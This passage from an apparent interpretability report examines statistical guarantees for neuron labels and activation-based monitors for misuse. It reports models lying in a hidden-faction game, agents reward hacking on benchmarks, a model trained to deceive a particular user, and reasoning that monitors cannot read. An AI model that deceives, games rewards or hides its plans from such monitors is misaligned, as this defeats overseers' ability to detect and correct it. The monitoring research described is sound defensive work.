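At 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 2,000-token conversation means generating a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover a whole transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. A full investigation with prompt edits costs Karvonen, Ong and colleagues one to two dollars per behaviour, which is cheap for an audit but not for every message a service handles. For most traffic, live monitoring therefore has to use labels, probes or something that takes similarly little compute, and keep generated descriptions and full investigations for selected cases.

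Researchers are looking for ways to choose the tokens worth describing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token in its test transcripts, to find which signals that take little compute predict a useful description. Bazzani and Mossing instead average the activations over a stretch of up to 256 tokens and describe the average. As long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage, this worked well for catching a model that had made up a fact, because the signs were present throughout the passage. It worked badly for secret words, which show up mainly at one token. The description of an average also may not be true of any single token in the stretch.

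Sampling, by contrast, can miss the one token that matters. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each response, though many responses were thousands of tokens long. They detected suspicion of a test less often this way than by reading what Claude wrote. They then looked at tokens right next to the sentences where Claude voiced its suspicion, and those descriptions didn't mention it either.

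## What guarantee can be given for a single activation?

Researchers measure the accuracy of every method for reading an activation, whether a label or an activation oracle, on inputs other than the one in question. Someone who has to act on a single firing would like a stronger statement, such as "this label is at least 95% likely to be right here". That requires a probability for this particular firing, and it isn't clear that one exists.

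### One firing, many rates

Suppose the "poisons" neuron fires in a forum post, and this is one of its 300 strongest firings. Readers have found the label right for 95% of those 300 firings, but for only 22% of firings in forum posts. Both figures are correct, and neither group contains the other, so we have two different probabilities that the label is right for this firing. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group whose frequency we use as the probability for one of its members. Checking the label on strong firings in forum posts would settle this conflict, but the firing is also on a particular word in a particular user's post, and grouping firings by word or user could produce new conflicts.

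Roth and Tolbert (2025) use a well-known example in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as a spectator, 10% as a Boy Scout and 33% as a Canadian.

These totals are enough to show that Alfred paid. The ten people who paid included nine Boy Scouts and two Canadians, so at least one of them was both, and only Alfred is both. The same arithmetic gives the bounds on a group's turnout, and in rare cases it determines what a single individual did. If eleven people had paid, the totals would be consistent with Alfred having paid or not.

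Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects not only frequentism, which defines probability as a frequency in a group, but also its main rivals, unless they are too uninformative to guide decisions. He proposes treating every probability as relative to a condition. The label then has one probability given a forum post, another given a strong firing, and none without a condition. The two figures no longer contradict each other, but Hájek concedes that we still have to decide which one to act on. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that calling single-case probabilities degrees of belief doesn't avoid the problem.

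In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) goes further and concludes that objective individual risks don't exist. He considers whether a rate might settle at a "deep" risk as we add more detail about a person, and finds little evidence that it would. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because the set of matching people shrinks until only that person is left. In one of his examples, a student named Karl is about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from his failure rate in other exams or from other students' failure rate in statistics, and the two will usually differ. Similarly, we could judge a neuron's label on one text by its record on other texts or by the record of other neurons' labels on the same text.

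Dawid then does the reverse, starting with a forecast for each individual and testing the forecasts against groups. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is right on average, but fails if we check only the odd days. A strict test would check every subset of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information. Any two forecasters who pass this test with the same information must agree in the long run. But either of them could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass, so the test doesn't determine the probability for any one day. In practice, Dawid advises placing some limited confidence in a single forecast if the forecaster has a good record on such tests.

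### Right on average or right for each input

Statisticians have worked out exactly how much a method can promise about individual cases. Let X be everything the user observes about a firing, including the text and the strength, and let Y be whether the concept is present. After training on n labelled firings, the method gives a set of answers C(X), which can be "present", "absent" or both. It has marginal coverage at level 1 − α if

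P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

which means that it is right often enough on average over all inputs. It has conditional coverage if

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x,

which means that it is right often enough for each kind of input.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference with a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25. The same can happen with a neuron's label. Suppose 97% of the neuron's firings on some service come from chemistry texts, where the label is right 98% of the time, and the rest come from forum posts, where it is right 22% of the time. A method that always answers "present" is right for 95.7% of firings, which satisfies a 95% marginal guarantee even though the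 method is wrong for 78% of firings in forum posts.

Split conformal prediction is an easy way to achieve marginal coverage. The analyst fits any model to half of the labelled data, measures its errors on the other half, and makes the prediction sets just wide enough to cover 95% of those cases. If new cases come from the same source, a new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the old ones, so the sets cover at least 95% of new cases. This works however bad the model is, though a bad model needs wider sets.

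Conditional coverage is a different matter. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that if a method has it for every possible distribution of the data, then

E[length of C(x)] = ∞

at almost every x that has no positive probability of its own. The doctor's predicted range would have to be infinitely wide on average.

The yes-or-no case shows why. Suppose an input x doesn't appear in the labelled data, and imagine two other worlds that match ours except in a tiny region around x, where the concept is always present in one and always absent in the other. The labelled data would almost certainly look the same in all three worlds, so the method would behave the same way in each. To meet the guarantee in both imagined worlds, its answer at x must include "present" with probability at least 1 − α and "absent" with probability at least 1 − α. It must therefore answer "present or absent"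 with probability at least 1 − 2α. For a 95% guarantee, at least 90% of its answers on such inputs would be useless, even if the label is in fact always right on them.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover texts, because each text has some positive probability. A common greeting may recur often enough for us to count how often the label is right on it. But a text with probability q has at most an nq chance of appearing among n labelled examples, which is practically zero for a 200-word forum post. For such texts, the argument holds almost unchanged.

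With enough examples near x, an analyst can estimate the rate at x by assuming something about the data, usually that similar inputs have similar rates. This assumption is risky for neurons, since changing a few words in a sentence can change whether "viper" refers to a snake or a car.

Barber and colleagues looked for a weaker guarantee that would need no such assumption, requiring coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all inputs. A crude way to get this is to ask for marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. Even if all the errors fall in one group of size δ, its error rate is then at most αδ/δ = α. For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, this method needs 99.5% coverage overall, which usually makes the sets very wide. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better.

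The difficulty comes from the word "every", because the possible groups include arbitrary collections of unrelated inputs. An analyst who chooses a short list of groups in advance can avoid this by calibrating each one separately. Between these extremes, the answer depends on how varied the groups are relative to the amount of data. Suppose each group consists of all inputs within some distance of a point in a space of d dimensions. Barber and colleagues show, for a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, that no method does better than the crude one if d is at least 2n + 1, where n is the number of labelled examples. For a layer with 5,001 activations, 2,500 labelled examples would be too few to improve on the crude method.

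Estimating the probability directly, instead of using sets, is also subject to impossibility results, and *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists them for the average outcome at a given x. If the outcome is whether the label is right, that average is the label's precision on exactly this kind of input.

### A guarantee about the neuron

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) offers statistical guarantees for neuron labels. One guarantee is that a set of candidate concepts contains the neuron's true concept with a known probability. Its example is a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and seems to rely on a neuron for lung opacity, when the neuron really responds to a hospital's markings on the image.

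They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that matches a given concept, while labelling searches for a concept that matches a given neuron. This lets them adapt standard results on how far a score on a sample can be from the score on all inputs. For precision, if the sample contains m firings and there are N candidate concepts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

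√(ln(2N/δ) / 2m)

for all the candidates at once. With 1,000 firings and one candidate, that is 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. With the 1,198 candidates in one list they use, it is 7.3 points.

This guarantee is useful, but it covers a rate, and some rates, such as accuracy, are little help in judging whether the concept is present when the neuron fires. In one of the paper's simulations, the concept occurs in one input in 1,000 and the neuron fires on 5% of inputs. The label's accuracy is 95.1%, but its precision is 1.8%, meaning that the concept is present in only 1.8% of the inputs on which the neuron fires.

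Yan and colleagues build the set of candidate concepts with a procedure called the bootstrap. They draw at random from the images used to label the neuron, putting each image back after drawing it, until they have a new collection of the same size. Some images appear in it several times and others not at all. They make 100 such collections, run the labelling method on each, and count how often each label wins. They then add labels to the set, starting with the most common, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

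Their theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the "desired concept". It assumes that this concept is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by some margin. The probability is over the choice of images for labelling, and the concept describes the neuron as a whole. If the set for our neuron contains only "poisons", the theorem guarantees, with at least that probability, that no other candidate describes the neuron better. That can be true even if the label is wrong for 40% of firings, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a single input.

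The proof also has a gap, because it treats the 100 runs as independent trials even though they all reuse one collection of images. If that collection is unrepresentative, all the runs can be wrong. For example, the top Quora questions for Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT unit were about songs. A hundred resamples of the Quora questions would probably all have given the unit a label about songs, and none would have shown that it responded to briefcases in novels.

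The formula also has a smaller error. p, the chance that one run gives the wrong label, is swapped with 1 − p between the main text and the appendix. If p is 1% and the set accounts for 95 runs, the first version gives a guarantee of 99.7% and the second gives practically zero. The swap is easy to fix, but more resampling wouldn't make the runs independent.

The bootstrap is still a good check on whether a label is stable. Yan and colleagues tried it with two labelling methods on image networks. In ResNet-50, the most common label was chosen in 67% of runs on average with one method and 79% with the other. In another network, ConvNeXt, the second method's figure fell to 28%, and about seven labels accounted for 90% of the runs. If resampling the same images changes a neuron's label, a user shouldn't rely on that label for any activation.

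### Guarantees for many groups at once

Multicalibration is a compromise between a guarantee on average and a guarantee for every input. Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, developed it to make predictions fair to many overlapping groups of people. For a neuron, it would apply to a predictor p(x) that gives the probability that the label is right for a firing x. The predictor is multicalibrated if, for every group g on a list and every value v that it gives,

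P(label is right | p(X) = v, X in g) ≈ v.

For example, when the predicted chance that the label is right is 30%, the label should be right about 30% of the time, both among firings in forum posts and among strong firings.

The usual algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value where the prediction differs from the observed rate, replaces the prediction with that rate, and repeats. Suppose the "poisons" neuron has 1,000 labelled firings, and the predictor starts by assigning each one 60%, the overall precision. The listed groups are forum posts, strong firings and all firings.

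| Step | Firings to correct | Label right | Old prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forum posts | 110 of 500 | 60% | 22% |
| 2 | All firings still at 60% | 490 of 500 | 60% | 98% |
| 3 | Strong firings now at 22% | 30 of 40 | 22% | 75% |
| 4 | Forum posts still at 22% | 80 of 460 | 22% | 17% |

The strong firing in a forum post, which had rates of 22% and 95%, now has a single prediction of 75%. Each correction reduces the average squared error by the share of firings corrected times the square of the change. In step 3, the reduction is 0.04 × 0.53², or about 0.011. The error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop if it ignores discrepancies below some tolerance.

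The 75% prediction is still a rate across 40 firings. If ten of them come from one user who writes about toxic relationships, the label could be wrong for all ten. The algorithm wouldn't detect this unless the list included that user or something that picks out such posts. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that multicalibration can miss groups that nobody chose in advance.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found such a hidden group when predicting whether a language model's answers are correct. Their predictor was already multicalibrated by topic. For a set of answers about computer security, its average confidence was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were correct. But errors on two groups of answers had cancelled out in that average. Where the model's written reasoning had considered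 several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

Adding groups based on the written reasoning reduced the squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. For a neuron, the groups might be based on which earlier neurons drove the firing. Fedorova and colleagues also show that extra groups can help only if they carry information about the predictor's errors that the existing groups lack, and even then an improvement isn't certain.

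Roth and Tolbert show how to find some missing groups automatically. When two predictors pass every test on the list but often disagree about the same firings, the analyst takes the firings where the first gives a clearly higher probability than the second, or those where it gives a clearly lower one, whichever group is larger. The label's actual rate in that group is a single number, so at least one predictor must be wrong about it. The analyst adds the group to the list, corrects a predictor that is wrong about it and repeats. In their worked case, about 34,000 examples (leaving aside constant factors) are enough to make two fairly good predictors agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases. The remaining 5% can still include the firing we care about, and Roth and Tolbert accept that their method doesn't solve the problem for a single case.

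For neurons, the main obstacle is getting enough labelled firings. At one minute per firing, a person would need about 570 hours to read 34,000 firings for a single neuron. A labelled firing counts towards every group that contains it, so the number of firings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises much faster as the smallest group shrinks. Estimating one group's precision to within 5 points takes up to about 385 firings from that group. If jailbreaks account for one firing in 1,000, a random sample would need about 385,000 firings to include 385 of them. A reader could read only the jailbreaks, provided they know how to recognise them.

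The labelled firings also have to resemble the firings the guarantee is applied to. Fedorova and colleagues call this the most significant limitation of multicalibration for language models, and warn that a predictor fitted to answers about trivia may do badly on politics. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) adds that a low calibration error doesn't show that a high-stakes use is safe. There may also be nothing to calibrate against if readers can't check the label, as with "intent to deceive".

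## What does an alarm from a labelled unit show about one conversation?

A company that runs a language model has to decide how to handle single conversations even without a guarantee about any activation. It has to choose whether to stop the model, send the conversation to a reviewer or do nothing, often while the model is still writing. A monitor helps by computing a score from the model's activations and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Google DeepMind already uses such monitors in Gemini, its main language model, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

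### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor tracks neurons or learned features chosen for their labels. For example, to catch people planning a poisoning, the company could flag every conversation in which the "poisons" neuron fires, without first collecting examples of poisoners' conversations. But the alarm is correct only if the label is true of this firing and the conversation is harmful. When an owner asks about a dog that has eaten chocolate, the label can be true even though the conversation is harmless.

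A second kind of monitor uses a probe, a small classifier trained to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones by their activations. Researchers train it on conversations that people or a language model have already marked as harmful or harmless. The probe doesn't use neuron labels, but it does depend on the training examples having been marked correctly and on the new conversation resembling them.

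The company can also have a reader, such as a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, describe the activation, and let a person or a program decide whether the description is alarming. This can reveal a problem that nobody thought to train a probe for. The alarm is right only if the description is true of this activation, and it is risky to assume so because readers' descriptions contain many made-up details.

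Whatever produces the score, the company has to turn results for single tokens into a judgement about a whole conversation. The "poisons" neuron has a false-alarm rate of only 0.04% per token. If its mistakes are scattered at random, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 2,000-token conversation that never mentions poison is 1 − 0.9996²⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%. A low rate per token can therefore still mean false alarms in more than half of such conversations.

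### One right alarm in a hundred

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, and 100 of them involve serious harm. Its monitor flags 95% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or 0.94%. An alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to almost 1%. But if the company closed an account at every alarm, it would close about 105 innocent accounts for each guilty one.

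For half of the alarms to be right at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless conversations. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require testing the monitor on about 31,500 harmless conversations without a single false alarm.

It is usually easier to run a second check only on the flagged conversations. If the second check has the same two rates and errs independently of the first, it keeps 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Precision rises from 0.94% to 47%, and the company misses ten harmful conversations instead of five.

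It is hard to find a second check whose errors are independent of the first's. Suppose many of the wrong alarms come from students asking about computer security, and the second check also makes mistakes on these questions, so that it flags 30% of the wrong alarms instead of 1%. About 3,000 wrong alarms then remain, and precision is only 2.9%. The company can measure this overlap by running the second check on alarms that reviewers have already found to be wrong and counting how many it flags. It can't learn this from the check's false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations.

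A labelled feature may add little as a second check on a probe, because both use the same activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) couldn't design a combination of classifiers that included learned features and consistently beat combinations without them.

A language model that reads the text is a more promising second check, since it uses different evidence. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for their probe. The system treats a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and as an attack if it scores above the higher one, and otherwise sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide.

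### Labelled units against trained probes

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors in their second post. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons in open models, using the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description and the J-lens reading of what it adds to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

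The first result matters because there would be little reason to read activations if a keyword search worked as well. The second suggests that a company with good examples should train a probe. But when a new kind of misuse appears, the company may not have examples yet, and it can use neurons chosen by label immediately.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that learned features were also worse than probes at recognising harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. To make the task hard, the researchers included harmless prompts that contained a harmful request but asked only how many words it had. A unit that responds to the topic of the request would fire on these prompts too.

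They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, reached 1.0 on held-out prompts of familiar kinds and 0.999 on new kinds. The best single features did much worse and couldn't fit the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt, where the researchers had expected features to have an advantage. They also mention a test on biology-related misuse in which features did slightly better than probes.

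Sam Marks objected that the experiment doesn't test whether features describe a model well. He argued that even with perfect features, a classifier built from a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. This is a fair objection to dismissing features altogether, but it doesn't matter to someone choosing a monitor, who needs the more accurate alarm whatever the reason.

Features helped the DeepMind researchers check their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. It could separate the prompts because only the harmless set contained questions. A probe trained on those prompts could have learned to treat questions as safe. The researchers removed such cues before the comparison, which presumably helped the probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can uncover similar cues.

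Most alarms can be false even when the AUROC is 0.999. Suppose 0.1% of harmless prompts score higher than every harmful prompt, and the rest score lower than every harmful prompt. The AUROC is then 0.999, but if one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, no threshold gives a precision above about 9%.

The largest recent test of a probe is on computer misuse. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on over a million labelled pieces of AI agents' sessions, each a single request, action or explanation. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful pieces, while a language model reading the text detected 72.7%. Earlier probes had tended to be less accurate than language models.

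If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a 5% false-alarm rate and a 93.1% hit rate give a precision of 0.19%, or about one correct alarm in 540. The real precision is probably higher, because the harmless sessions in the test were deliberately difficult and ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms. However, the 93.1% hit rate may be too high, because the test omits the most doubtful cases. A language model labelled each piece by answering a fixed set of questions, and left it unlabelled when the answers allowed both verdicts.

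### Deception features that stayed silent

Someone worried that a model is lying might search a catalogue of learned features for "deception" and watch the matching features. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues tried this in *The Secret Agenda* (2025), using a game in which each player belongs to a secret faction. The model secretly leads one faction, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though Grok 3 lied in only two of ten games.

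The researchers then looked at features in a Gemma model during such lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of the examples. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, they also turned more than 100 features related to deception up or down, and the model kept lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

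One likely explanation is that the labels describe texts about deception, such as a report of a fraud trial. The sentence "I am a Liberal" is a lie when the speaker belongs to the other side, but nothing in its wording has to do with lying. A label written from passages like the fraud report can be correct for those passages and still be useless for detecting lies.

This evidence is preliminary, with between 2 and 30 games per model. A second experiment, which didn't use labels, gave better results. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information. The average activations of learned features separated the responses that made the trade from those that refused. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These features may have responded to the trade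 order in the text, which a reader could see without a monitor.

### The same monitor where cheating is common

Probes look more convincing for reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a good score by a shortcut, such as copying the answer key, instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies it. Goodfire found the signal by comparing average activations on simple, artificial code examples, then built probes to detect it. The probes caught cases that a language model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning, and also worked on data well beyond the training examples.

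To check what the signal means, Goodfire looked at the internet texts that activate it most, which is the usual way to label a neuron and has the usual weaknesses. One text describes manufacturers who build computers to do well on a speed test and not much else. The texts are about cheating, just as the silent features' labels were about deception, so the probes' success on actual cheating is much better evidence than the texts.

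Goodfire tested three open models on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. An alarm is far more likely to be correct when the behaviour is this common. If half of the runs involved cheating, the monitor from the worked example, with its 95% hit rate and 1% false-alarm rate, would be right for about 99% of its alarms, compared with fewer than 1% when one conversation in 10,000 was harmful.

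### When nobody can tell whether the alarm is right

These calculations need someone to decide which conversations were harmful or which runs involved cheating. A reviewer can often identify cheating by comparing an agent's work with the answer key. Deception is harder to identify, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). The paper focuses on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A transcript can show that a statement is false, but not what the model believed or wanted when it wrote it.

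A model may make a false statement by reflex. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, and it then deceives her much as an opossum deceives a predator by playing dead. The model may also be playing a role. In one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a guard who has to hide a possible security breach from the president, and its reply opens with a novelistic description of itself snapping to attention. Or the prompt may change the model's beliefs. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, the researchers had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, it was making an honest mistake when it said it was Qwen.

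The same doubt applies to the Secret Agenda game. Its instructions tell the model to play ruthlessly to win, and players in such games are expected to lie about which side they are on. If these lies count as deception, the four features missed most of them. But the features' inactivity may have been correct if a player who lies in a game isn't really deceiving anyone, and the activations alone can't settle which is true.

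Wrong labels can also make the worse of two monitors look better. Suppose a test set has 100 transcripts labelled as deceptive, but 40 of them are role-play. A perfect detector of deception would flag the other 60 and get a hit rate of 60%. A detector that responds to false statements would flag all 100 and get a hit rate of 100%.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda considered several ways round the problem. Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its motive, but they would still have to establish what it knows. They could take their labels from written reasoning that contains a plan to deceive, but a monitor might then learn to recognise the written plan and be least useful when there isn't one. They can also try to train a belief into a model, though this doesn't always succeed. Agents provide better evidence than chatbots because their actions can contradict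 their words, but cases from real use have more competing explanations. A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody has a reliable set of strategic lies to test it on.

The most useful way to investigate a single flagged conversation is to change the situation and run it again, for example with a user who already knows the truth. If the model stops making the false statement, it was probably responding to what the user believed. If it still makes the statement, this is more likely a habit than a strategy. Rerunning is slow, but it gives evidence about that conversation, whereas the alarm shows only that the activations resemble those from transcripts that somebody labelled deceptive.

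### What monitors are good for

A monitor whose alarms are nearly always wrong can still be very good at sorting conversations. Suppose the company's reviewers have time to read 1,000 of the million conversations in the worked example. If they choose at random, they will most likely find no harmful ones, since the expected number is 0.1. If they choose at random among the alarms, they will find about nine. They can find more by starting with the highest scores, if those are more often right. A wrong alarm then takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, which is much less harmful than closing an innocent person's account.

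Probes also take little enough compute to run on everything. In one test, the probe that Alfano and colleagues built reduced the system's throughput by only 0.6%, with an extra processor to run it. It scores each token while the model is working, so it can raise an alarm in time to interrupt a response.

Text monitors may also become less reliable. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team now works on monitoring misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a plan doesn't appear in the text, a second language model can't find it by reading the text, and a weak signal from the activations may be the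 only reason to look more closely.

This is a good reason to build monitors of activations, but it doesn't make their alarms more accurate. It also makes the monitors harder to test, because researchers have often relied on written reasoning to identify deceptive cases. An alarm can at least prompt an investigation by other means, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their readers' descriptions in this way.

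### What a monitor's report should state

A report on an alarm should give the threshold and the version of the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes whose threshold stays fixed while the model receives harmless updates. The false-alarm rate shifted, although the AUROC changed little. This can happen if an update raises every score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking intact but pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold. In the worked example, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would halve the precision, from 0.94% to 0.47%. Checking the ranking missed most of the damaging updates, but remeasuring the false-alarm rate on trusted harmless prompts caught most of them. The report should therefore also give the date when that rate was last measured.

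Precision belongs in the report too, for the kind of conversation that set off the alarm. Suppose the million conversations divide like this:

| | Computer security | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Harmful conversations | 80 | 20 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 0.53% |
| Right alarms | 76 | 19 |
| All alarms | 5,068 | 5,026 |
| Precision | 1.5% | 0.38% |

The monitor raises false alarms on harmless security conversations about 19 times as often as on other harmless conversations. Its alarms on security conversations are still four times as likely to be right, because harm is much more common in that group. A reviewer who saw only the false-alarm rates would put more trust in alarms from other conversations, which are less likely to be right. The overall precision of 0.94% is not accurate for either group.

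The reader of the report also needs to know what data these figures come from, who labelled it, which doubtful cases they left out, and whether the rates are per token, per passage or per conversation. Kramár and colleagues list their probe's errors separately for nine kinds of test data, including long prompts, conversations with several turns and harmless requests that resemble attacks. Separate figures are useful because probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, possibly because the scores were averaged over the whole prompt. If ten harmful tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.99, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful passage.

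Finally, the report should explain what the absence of an alarm means. In the worked example, about one in 198,000 conversations without an alarm is harmful. The chance was already only one in 10,000 before the monitor ran, so the absence of an alarm reduced it by a factor of 20. This factor depends on the monitor's hit rate for the kind of harm in question. If the monitor catches only 10% of some new kind, the absence of an alarm reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.1, and if nobody has tested the monitor on that kind, the factor is unknown. The result also applies only to what the monitor examined, which may be a few sampled tokens of a long response.
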